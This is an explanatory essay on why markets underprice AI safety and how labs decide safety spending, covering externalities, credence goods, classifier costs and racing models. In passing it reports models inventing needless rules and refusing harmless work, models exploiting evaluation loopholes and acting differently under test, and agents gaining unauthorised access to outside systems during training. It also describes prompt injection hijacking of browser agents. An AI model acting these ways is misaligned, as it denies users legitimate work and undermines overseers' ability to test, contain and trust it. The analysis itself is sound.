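# What can guide AI labs' spending on safety when users do not pay for it

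## What a price tells a firm, and why safety often has none

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They also spend money on making the models safer. Much of it goes on safety tooling, which includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, pre-release tests, monitoring of models in use, and research into how a model arrives at its output. This tooling produces safety properties, which are features of an AI system, or of how a lab handles it, that lower the chance or size of harm to anyone. Labs also make deployment choices, which cover whether to use or release a model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. All this takes money or time, and labs must decide how much is enough. Most businesses can base such decisions partly on the prices customers will pay, but AI labs often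 can't do this for safety.

Suppose a firm sells a kettle for $30, and its engineers propose two improvements, a quieter boil and a lid that opens with one hand. Either would add $2 to the cost of making a kettle. The firm puts both versions on sale and finds that buyers will pay $35 for the quiet kettle but only $31 for the one with the better lid. It now knows that buyers value quiet at more than it costs and the lid at less, which its engineers could not have worked out at their desks. Compared with the standard model, the firm earns $3 more on each quiet kettle and would earn $1 less on each kettle with the better lid. The firm therefore learns from the price which improvement buyers value, and is rewarded for making it.

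*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the classic account of prices as information. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply fails. The price rises, users of tin economise, and makers of substitutes expand, though hardly any of them know what happened, or even whether the cause was new demand or lost supply. The relevant knowledge is scattered among thousands of people, and no central office could collect it in time. The price summarises it in a number that each firm can weigh against its other costs.

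He also mentioned the reward, writing of the need for "inducements" that lead people to do desirable things without orders. In *Free to Choose* (1980), in a passage that Econlib reproduces, Milton and Rose Friedman connected this reward to the information that prices carry. They argued that if people's income did not depend on the prices they receive, they would have little reason to look for that information or act on it. In an ordinary market, a price provides both the information and the reward, but a firm can get either one without the other. For example, a firm can learn from a survey what people want without earning any money, while a flat subsidy for "AI safety" would pay a lab without giving it any information about which safeguard to build.

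### Two ways of not paying

The statement that users do not pay for safety can mean two things. Many people use AI assistants for free, although the lab may still earn money from advertising or from those who later subscribe. Others pay for a bundle. A subscriber who spends $20 a month gets writing help, coding, speed, a privacy policy and a set of safeguards for a single price. The lab cannot tell from that payment how much of it was for the safeguards, or whether the subscriber would have preferred fewer of them.

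Using a product for free is different from not paying for a particular property of it. A bank with a large contract may pay nothing for a safeguard that protects strangers, while a free user may care enough about privacy to leave over it. Not paying for the property is the harder problem, because charging every user would not solve it.

Experiments can estimate how much users value each feature in a bundle. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), respondents chose between plans whose features and prices varied independently. The paper estimates that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. The exact dollar figures deserve some caution because respondents were not making real purchases. But the ranking is the kind of information a price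 provides, and it ran against the public debate, which had centred on training. All these features protect the person who pays. A safety property can carry a price when it benefits the customer and the customer can see that it is on offer.

### Four reasons a price may be missing

The best-known reason is an externality, which Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, defines as an effect on people outside a transaction that its price does not fully capture. When someone buys a loud motorcycle, the neighbours lose sleep, but neither the rider nor the dealer has to pay for that, so the manufacturer has little to gain from a better silencer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, gives an AI example. When people use an AI system to create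 sexual images of real people without their consent, the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. The person making the images is the customer and would presumably pay more for a model with weaker safeguards, so revenue gives the lab a reason to weaken them.

Public goods pose a different difficulty. Many people can enjoy a public good at once, and nobody can easily exclude those who have not paid. A flood wall protects every house behind it, even those whose owners refused to contribute, so each owner is tempted to wait for the others to pay. Safety research is much like this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls it "essentially a public good" because it combines large upfront costs with spillovers to other firms. A lab that spends heavily on a method for detecting deception in models, and then publishes it, pays the whole cost, while its rivals get the method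 for nothing. If the lab keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. Some safety tools are not public goods in this sense, such as a classifier that runs only on one lab's own traffic, although it may well protect third parties.

Buyers cannot judge some properties of a product even after using it. Products with such properties are called credence goods, a term that Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The usual classification, set out by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguishes them from petrol, whose qualities buyers know in advance, clothes, which they can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. The stock example of a credence good is car repair, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.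 *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) collects evidence that sellers exploit this. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did, and in a field experiment in Athens, taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way.

AI safety fits the definition. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that developers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models, so a buyer comparing scores would have seen no difference. A user who got a kind but wrong answer might never find out. Safety differs from car repair in that the buyer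 often cannot tell whether a safeguard is sufficient, which tempts the seller to supply too little. The owner of the repaired car at least knows that the repair was sufficient, so the mechanic is tempted to sell too much instead.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad one. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners value a car at $1,000 per unit of quality while buyers value it at $1,500. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price. At a price of p thousand dollars, where p is at most 2, owners offer only cars of quality p or lower, so the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer, such a car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, thousand dollars, which is less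 than the price. Above $2,000 every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only $1,500 to a buyer. No trade takes place at any price. If both sides had been equally ignorant, the cars would have sold, so trade fails because sellers know more than buyers. AI has the same imbalance. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and that they leave much of this undisclosed.

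The AI market has not vanished, because buyers can judge speed and usefulness well enough. Akerlof's more relevant point is that when buyers judge a seller by the average of its group, most of the return on good quality goes to the group. If a lab quietly makes its model safer, it slightly improves the reputation of AI in general but barely increases its own sales.

Disclosure can partly fix this problem. In an experiment with AI systems of hidden quality, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) found that participants used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad ones were rare. Even partial disclosure steered them away from the bad systems. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) let people bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. The paper concedes that many real labels could not match such a guarantee.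 Still, the bids suggest that users who seem indifferent to safety sometimes just can't tell which products are safe.

The remaining reason is that accidents are rare. Even with a device as simple as a smoke alarm, most owners of a bad one are as satisfied as owners of a good one, because most households never have a fire. Suppose one AI model causes a grave accident once in 10,000 customer-years of use and another once in 1,000. After five years, a customer of the safer model has a 99.95% chance of having seen no accident, and a customer of the more dangerous one has a 99.5% chance, so almost none of them could detect the tenfold difference in risk from their own experience. For house fires, somebody can pool the records of millions of homes. Nobody has such records for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI model helped a novice to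 build, so customer experience could not have prompted the safeguards that several companies added to new models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added them because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices this kind of help.

Bengio and colleagues discuss several of these problems together as market failures. They write that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms fall on third parties. A single safeguard can face several of these problems at once. Screening requests for help with weapons protects strangers, buyers cannot check how well it works, and the event it guards against is rare. A trustworthy label would show buyers how well the screening works, but the other problems would remain. Customers would still have no selfish reason to pay for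 protecting strangers.

### The argument in premises

From here it is a short way to the claim that labs are flying blind on safety. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Labs fund what earns revenue.
2. Users do not reward many safety properties.
3. Nothing else carries the same information and reward as a price.
4. So labs make their choices about those properties without guidance.

The premise about revenue is too strong if taken literally. Companies added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 without any obvious payment from users, though they may have been thinking of lawsuits or their reputation. A weaker premise is enough for the argument, namely that when a safeguard and a product feature compete for the same engineers or launch date, labs usually choose between them based on revenue. Economic models of competition between labs and records of labs' internal decisions are both relevant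 to this weaker premise.

The premise that users do not pay for safety fails for some properties, as the privacy experiments show. How far it holds depends on who benefits from each safeguard, what ratings and usage data reveal about users' wishes, and what businesses and governments demand in their contracts. Business customers may be the largest exception. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which firms that build products on a lab's AI bear their own safety-related costs and will therefore pay more for a safer AI, although the model leaves out catastrophic risks.

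Most of the dispute concerns the claim that nothing else can guide safety choices as a price would. A substitute signal is any other source of information or reward that could guide those choices where no price exists. Substitute signals include user feedback, reputation, procurement, liability, insurance, regulation, outside audits and a lab's own internal rules, and the evidence on each bears on the claim. Akerlof had already listed guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that arise to counter uncertainty about quality, and liability, reputation and regulation closely resemble them.

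In his essay, Hayek thought prices indispensable for using knowledge of local and passing circumstances, but he allowed that a body of well-chosen experts might be best placed to handle scientific knowledge, though the difficulty then becomes choosing the experts. How likely a model is to help a weapon-maker is largely a scientific question, so the lack of a price may matter less there than the argument assumes. But knowledge of how much risk the public would accept in exchange for a useful model is dispersed, and experts have no special access to it.

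The conclusion should also be weaker. If some substitutes partly work, labs have poor guidance rather than none, and the important question is how poor it is.

### Five tests for a substitute signal

A substitute is useful so far as it does what a working price would do. That gives five questions to put to each candidate.

1. Does it track real safety? If it follows something else, such as how cautious a model sounds, money will flow to that instead.
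2. Does it rank options at the margin? A lab seldom chooses between safety and no safety; it has to decide whether the next million dollars should go to monitoring or to longer testing, and a pass-or-fail verdict cannot settle that.
3. Does it arrive before the harm? The kettle firm can correct a mistake in next year's model, whereas some AI accidents may allow no second attempt.
4. Is it large enough to matter? A possible fine of $1 million will not delay a launch worth $100 million.
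5. Is it hard to game? Once money depends on a measure, a lab can profit by improving the measure and leaving the risk where it was.

With AI, the model itself can game a test, even if the firm does not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a lab may get a flattering result without trying to. Ordinary prices also fall short on these questions. The kettle firm's price reflects what buyers believe about the kettle, and advertising can shift that belief. A substitute for prices should therefore be compared with prices as they work in real markets, including their errors.

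## Who benefits from each safety property, and who bears its cost

Whether customers will pay for a safety property depends on who benefits from it and whether the buyer can observe the benefit. The table classifies five properties by these two factors.

| Safety property | Who gains | Can the buyer observe the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and resistance to prompt injection | The customer | Partly, through tests and daily use |
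| Protection of a distressed user | The user, who may not want it | Rarely, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise |
| Refusal to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Mostly strangers | No, though buyers do notice when the model refuses harmless requests |
| Alignment of highly autonomous models | Everyone | Everyday failures yes, rare and grave ones no |
| Containment during internal training and testing | Outsiders and the lab itself | No, because no customer is present |

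### The customer's own safety

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks such as browsing or sending email. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. The user may lose files or money, and so has a selfish reason to pay for protection.

Labs publish figures on how often attackers hijack their AI agents. VentureBeat, citing the system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and real attackers will look for scenarios that the lab did not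 try.

Such figures are of little use to buyers if each lab measures differently. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only one route of attack and gave a robustness score, where higher is better, while Anthropic gave attackers' success rates. A shared benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan makes comparison easier. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers allowed 15 attempts on this benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank can estimate how much that difference is worth to it.

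Payment can reward this property better than the other four, but the reward may still be too small. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the lab may underinvest even though the firms building on its model want safety, because the lab does not receive the full value a safer model creates.

### Users who may not want protection

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they want to die. A safeguard might end a role-play and give the number of a crisis line. If it works, it benefits the user more than anything else the product does. But the user may also find the reply cold and switch to a rival service that continues the role-play, in which case the lab loses a subscription because its safeguard worked. The warmth that keeps a distressed user paying may also come with worse advice, since models tuned for warmth made more errors in a study that Bengio and colleagues describe.

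Parents choosing a family plan and schools want the protection, so they may be more willing to pay for it than the users themselves. Some adults might also choose it for themselves in a calm moment, much as some gamblers ask casinos to bar them. But none of these buyers can see what would have happened without the safeguard, so they would have to rely on the lab's claim that it works.

### Strangers

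A model's refusal to help with weapons or cyberattacks mainly protects people who have no contract with the lab. Customers are among the possible victims, but a hospital that buys a well-guarded model is no safer from hackers than one that buys nothing. Both would be safer if every lab guarded its models, but one hospital's purchase hardly affects whether labs do so.

Some customers would pay to have the safeguards removed, because security professionals and biologists need many of the capabilities that attackers want. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of approved organisations, has some of these safeguards lifted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the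 fragments of text by which labs bill). Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 by vetting customers instead of charging more, so its price doesn't show how much they would have paid for it. That figure would in any case have measured only the burden of the safeguards on customers, and left out the benefit to other people's safety.

Some restrictions of this kind serve the lab rather than strangers. For two days in June, Anthropic also placed hidden limits on some Fable 5 queries about language-model research. An Anthropic executive said that the limits were meant to stop people from using Claude to develop other AI models, and that hiding them had been a mistake. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), citing Wired, describes the target as competitors building rival systems. A lab has reason to protect itself from competitors without payment from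 users, so its spending on such limits is poor evidence that it would also spend to protect the public.

### Harm without a malicious user

A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Alignment matters more as models do more without supervision. OpenAI warns that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm even if no one misuses it, both inside the lab and after release.

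Customers notice some failures of alignment. Infobae describes one that Anthropic calls excessive caution, in which Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Users complained, and Anthropic is working on a fix. But customers cannot see how a model would act in situations that have not yet come up. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra was less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means roughly that an overseer would find it harder to detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. An office using Astra to prepare invoices would not have noticed the difference. Payment can therefore reward alignment that shows in daily work, but a model that behaves well only in ordinary conditions earns as much as one that would behave well in all conditions.

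Containment means keeping a model within the systems that the lab has set aside for its training or testing. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. It found three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth by later checking a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. No one, including the affected organisations, had bought the tests.

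No one buys containment, so payment cannot reward it directly. The lab still has some reason to provide it, to protect its own systems and secrets. But customers cannot tell from the finished model's answers how carefully the lab ran the training. OpenAI says that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the most capable models in internal use and in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. A review of the finished product could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring.

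### Harms that customers and strangers share

The classification has borderline cases. If a hidden instruction causes a clinic's AI agent to send out patient records, the clinic pays for the clean-up and loses business, while its patients may face fraud for years. The clinic will buy a safeguard that costs less than its own expected loss, and its patients will be protected at no charge to them. But it will turn down a stronger safeguard that is worth its cost only when the patients' losses are counted too. The market therefore supplies some protection, but too little.

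Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse of its models involves credentials stolen from business customers, which is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. This monitoring protects both the business whose account was stolen and the people the thief is attacking. A business may well want it for its own protection alone.

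### What safety tooling costs

Misuse classifiers have the best published data on their drawbacks. They are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block the answer if it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first-generation system, reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it rests on about 19 extra refusals.

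*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It starts with a probe, which checks calculations the model is already making and uses very little computing. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier. The system needs 3.5% of the computing of the older design, and testers found fewer serious weaknesses in it. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage would probably be higher for a small model, since the full classifier would stay the same size.

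The saving in computing is large, but refusals fell by only about a third on a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic describes a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused only 0.073% of queries. They also tested an intermediate version that refused 0.036%. Anthropic accepted the final system's slightly higher refusal rate because the intermediate version used about eight times as much computing.

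Other labs cut costs in similar ways. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind uses probes to catch cyber misuse of its Gemini models, and that OpenAI screens all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse with a fast classifier followed by a stronger one. The drawback is that the stronger classifier never checks what the fast one lets through. Published costs for some safety tools are much vaguer. OpenAI looks for signs of misalignment in all the tool-using work Astra does for customers, and says only that this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost".

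Safety checks can also make users wait. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a small test with older models in which adding a second checking model after the first raised the median time from 0.67 to 1.83 seconds. Anthropic's classifiers avoid some of this delay by checking the answer while the model is still generating it.

Spending more on a better checking model may not give strangers more protection from misuse. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of checking models, found that on jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, newer or larger models within a family mostly raised fewer false alarms and did not catch materially more misuse. Customers benefit from fewer false alarms and notice the difference, so the part of the spending that makes safeguards less annoying has a commercial reward.

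### Who pays for wrong refusals

The 0.05% figure applies to classifiers for a narrow set of dangerous subjects. Fable 5's safeguards cover much more, and at launch Anthropic said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. The two figures are not comparable, because a session can contain many queries, but the broader safeguards clearly caught a lot of harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks requests it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one. Anthropic lists debugging, secure coding and installing security patches among the harmless tasks that this margin may catch. it-daily's *False Positives* describes cases in which Fable 5 switched to the weaker model when asked to look for unused lines of code, and in which words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project could set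 off the safeguard.

Fable 5's safeguards burdened biologists more than programmers. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. An update in August cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. A safeguard can be too strict for society as well as too weak, because if it slows work on a new medicine, it harms future patients, who, like the possible victims of a biological weapon, are not party to the transaction.

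Labs have several ways to reduce or shift these costs. Anthropic says that on the newer Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 its safeguards divert or block only a narrow set of higher-risk requests, and that it considers signs of an account's trustworthiness. When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 request, Anthropic also absorbs a little of the expense by offering a credit that lowers the bill for sending the request to another model.

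Another option is to flag conversations without blocking them. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of harm right after answering. On Fable 5, it catches 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate would anger many users if every flag blocked an answer, but here a flag only leads to further review. The disadvantage is that the user already has the answer by the time the conversation is flagged.

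Monitoring across many sessions also requires stored data, and many regulated firms found Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models hard to accept. Safety work takes staff and time too. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve containment. Customers were not billed for either measure, but both presumably delayed products that would have used those staff and computers.

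### A worthwhile safeguard that loses money

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year running its models for customers, and a new classifier would add 2%, or $200 million, to that cost. Suppose also that the classifier would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year, of which customers would bear 5%. The classifier would then be worth $50 million a year to customers and $1 billion a year to society as a whole.

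Even if the lab could charge customers the full $50 million, it would lose $150 million a year, while society would be $800 million better off. A lab that went by revenue alone would leave the classifier out, even if every customer understood perfectly how well it worked. Customers would have to bear 20% of the harm, instead of 5%, for the classifier to pay for itself.

Making a safety tool cheaper can make it worthwhile for society without making it profitable for the lab. If the classifier added 23.7% to serving costs, as Anthropic's first version did, it would cost $2.37 billion, and even a lab that valued strangers' interests as much as its shareholders' should not run it. At 1%, it would cost $100 million, which is well worth it for society but still twice what buyers would pay. Revenue alone would justify the classifier only if it added less than 0.5%.

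Wrong refusals weaken the commercial case for the classifier. If it also blocks harmless requests worth $40 million to customers, society's net gain falls only from $800 million to $760 million, but the value to buyers falls from $50 million to $10 million. The lab therefore has a much stronger commercial reason to reduce wrong refusals than to catch more misuse.

The lab in this example also can't learn from sales that the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of harm. It knows the $200 million cost from its own accounts and might estimate the $50 million from what customers choose. A second safeguard might also cost $200 million but prevent only $100 million of harm, half of it to customers. Customers would again pay $50 million, so the lab couldn't distinguish the two safeguards by revenue, although the first would leave society $800 million better off and the second would leave it $100 million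 worse off.

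## What economic models say about competition and safety spending

The lab in the classifier example had no competitors. Two recent economic models seem to disagree about whether competition raises or lowers safety spending. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that competing firms shift resources from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

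However, the competitors in *Market Incentives* are businesses, such as travel agencies, that use a lab's AI to serve their own customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study labs racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

### Businesses that build on a lab's model

Suppose several travel agencies run their customer-service chatbots on the same lab's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses goodwill or pays a penalty, while the lab loses nothing directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses this example to introduce a model with one lab and several competing firms, which act in this order:

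1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its AI.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the lab over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

In the model, everyone maximises profit at each step and anticipates the later steps. The lab cares about safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer AI.

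Each unit a firm sells costs it a + b/N^β, where N is the number of safety training examples used for its product. The term a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b sets the size of the cost that training can reduce, and β measures how fast training reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the examples halves the reducible cost. The formula follows the scaling laws of machine learning, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows.

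Both the lab and the firm contribute examples. A firm's own k examples count in full. The lab's n examples are less relevant to any one firm's business, so they count only as n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 25 examples from the lab are worth 5 of the firm's own. But the lab's examples help every firm at once.

Let λ be the price of one example and A the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one. When there are N examples in total, an extra one saves the firm about βbA/N^(β+1). The firm keeps adding examples until this saving falls to λ, which happens at a total of k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). If the lab has supplied fewer than k_m examples, the firm adds the rest; otherwise it adds none.

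If, for example, β = 1, bA = 400 and λ = 1, the target is the square root of 400, or 20. The twentieth example saves the firm about 1.05 and costs it 1, while a twenty-first would save only 0.95.

Competition affects the target through A. An agency that cuts its costs can take customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With ten agencies whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), three-quarters of what an agency gains by cutting its costs comes at its rivals' expense. Each agency aims for 20 examples when they compete. If the ten agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would ignore the gains that come from rivals and aim for only 10 each.

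Adding competitors does not necessarily make products safer. With more firms in the market, each sells less and so loses less when its cost per unit rises. If only two firms shared this market, each would aim for 30 examples. Competition makes firms choose more safety than they would jointly want, but a market with many firms can still end up with less safety than a market with few. The disagreement with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on this point is smaller than it looks.

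### Why the lab spends too little

How much the lab spends depends on how much of the benefit it can collect. Suppose ρ is 0.5, an example costs the lab 1, and firms pay a flat subscription. Suppose also that the lab's bargaining power is 0.5, so it collects half of what each firm gains from using the AI. The lab then chooses n = 6.25, of which one unit represents the AI's safety before any extra training and costs nothing. The lab's contribution counts as 2.5 examples for each firm, and each firm adds 17.5 to reach its target of 20.

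At that point, one more example would save the ten firms about 2 in total. The lab would get half of this, which only just covers its cost, so it stops. The industry as a whole would gain most if the lab continued to n = 25, where a further example saves the ten firms together about what it costs. The extra examples would cost the lab 18.75 and save the firms 25, but the lab would recover only 12.5 in higher fees. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for the extra training, but each bargains alone, and only after the lab has made its choice.

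Here the lab's underinvestment wastes money but makes no product less safe, because the firms top up the total to 20 either way. Firms cannot always top up, however. A travel agency can train its chatbot on its own bookings, but no customer can improve the containment of a lab's training runs. If the firms could not top up at all, the lab would supply n = 100 under the same formulas, which would count as 10 examples for each firm, half the level they would otherwise have reached.

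The example also shows that the lab can learn from the fees what safety training costs its customers, but not how much harm the training prevents. As long as firms top up the lab's training with their own examples, more training by the lab saves them the cost of some of those examples but prevents no additional accidents. The lab's best choice therefore does not depend on b. If accidents became twice as costly, the firms would raise their target from 20 to about 28, but the lab would still stop at 6.25.

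This changes when the lab has so many customers that it is worthwhile for it to do all the training itself. With 160 firms, and bA still at 400, the lab would supply enough for a total of about 25 and the firms would add nothing. Costlier accidents would then lead the lab to spend more. Large labs have more than 160 business customers, so this may be the more realistic case for safeguards that suit every industry.

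A per-token fee raises a firm's costs with every sale, so the firm loses more from the fee than the lab gains. In the ten-firm example, switching from subscriptions to per-token fees would lower the lab's choice from 6.25 to about 4.1.

### Standards, fines and subsidies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* also derives the effects of several policies. With the numbers used so far, its formulas give these results:

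| Policy | Lab's examples (n) | Examples each firm adds | Total that counts for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Minimum total of 30 for each firm's product | 6.25 | 27.5 | 30 |
| Minimum of 25 for the lab | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Fines that double b | 6.25 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| Subsidy that halves the firms' cost per example | 1.56 | 27.0 | 28.3 |
| Subsidy that halves the lab's cost per example | 25 | 15 | 20 |

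A minimum standard for finished products has an effect only if it exceeds the 20 that firms would choose anyway. A minimum of 30 lowers each firm's accident costs by about 6.7 but raises its training costs by 10. The lab shares the net loss, because firms that gain less from the AI will pay a lower fee. If the standard is too strict, firms may stop using the AI.

An audit that makes the lab quadruple its training leaves total safety unchanged because the firms then do less themselves. The audit still saves the industry money, since the lab does the work once for all ten firms. Total safety would rise only if the auditor required more than 400 examples, and that might cost the lab enough to drive it out of the market.

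If fines double b, the number of accidents that training can prevent falls by only about 29%, because each additional example prevents fewer accidents than the one before. A regulator would have to quadruple b to halve the number of those accidents.

Subsidising the firms' training achieves as much as the fines and leaves the firms with higher profits, but the public pays for it. It also leads the lab to cut its own training to 1.56, because firms value the lab's training less when they can train cheaply themselves. A subsidy that halves the lab's costs brings its training up to the 25 that the industry wants, though total safety stays at 20. The regulator could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

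None of these policies lowers total safety in the model, whereas in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation can reduce it. The lab is not liable for accidents in the main model, but it is in an extension. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the lab, safety spending stays the same, because the lab raises its fees to cover the cost. Liability that neither the firms nor the lab had before can increase safety spending, provided that training can prevent most of the accidents it covers.

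These results apply only to ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more training, not to catastrophes. The underlying economic model assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, which would be difficult if AI systems behave differently during tests. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it doesn't account for problems such as Fable 5's mistaken refusals.

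The model's main measure of welfare is also too narrow, because it adds up profits and consumers' gains from their purchases but omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. By this measure, the best target in the ten-firm example is about 19.4, so the firms' target of 20 looks slightly too high.

Another extension includes harm to consumers, which raises the best target, but firms would still stop at 20. If accidents harm consumers as much as firms, and training could in principle eliminate all of that harm, the best target would be about 26. If firms bore only 5% of the total harm, as customers did in the classifier example, the best target would be roughly 80, although the formula is less reliable for harms that large.

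### Labs that race each other

In *Market Incentives*, safety training costs money but never delays anything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), an early statement of the problem by three researchers then at OpenAI, treats delay as the main drawback of safety work. If the first company to build a system gets the largest reward, a company can improve its chances of being first by cutting its safety work. Its rivals then fall behind unless they cut theirs too. Once they all have, they are about where they were in the race, but their systems are more dangerous.

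This is a collective-action problem, a situation in which all the participants would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues point out that such problems can benefit the public. In a price war, for example, sellers lose but buyers pay less. But a race that cuts safety is worse for both the public and the companies.

The argument assumes that coming first brings a real advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that it may not, since latecomers can often use the leader's research and learn more about the market before they enter. They also asked why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to cut safety. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure already make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures.

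Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this kind of race formally. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources, such as money and computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but slows its arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

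In the model, firms race to AGI even when the market is above a critical size, where reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that size, the expected value is positive.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the first lab to build AGI gains 60 if there is no catastrophe, and every lab, including any that has left the race, loses 100 if there is one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with one lab, 35% with two and 40% with three. With two labs, AGI is worth 0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 100 = 4 to whichever lab builds it. With three, it is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4, so even a lab that was certain to win would prefer that nobody built it.

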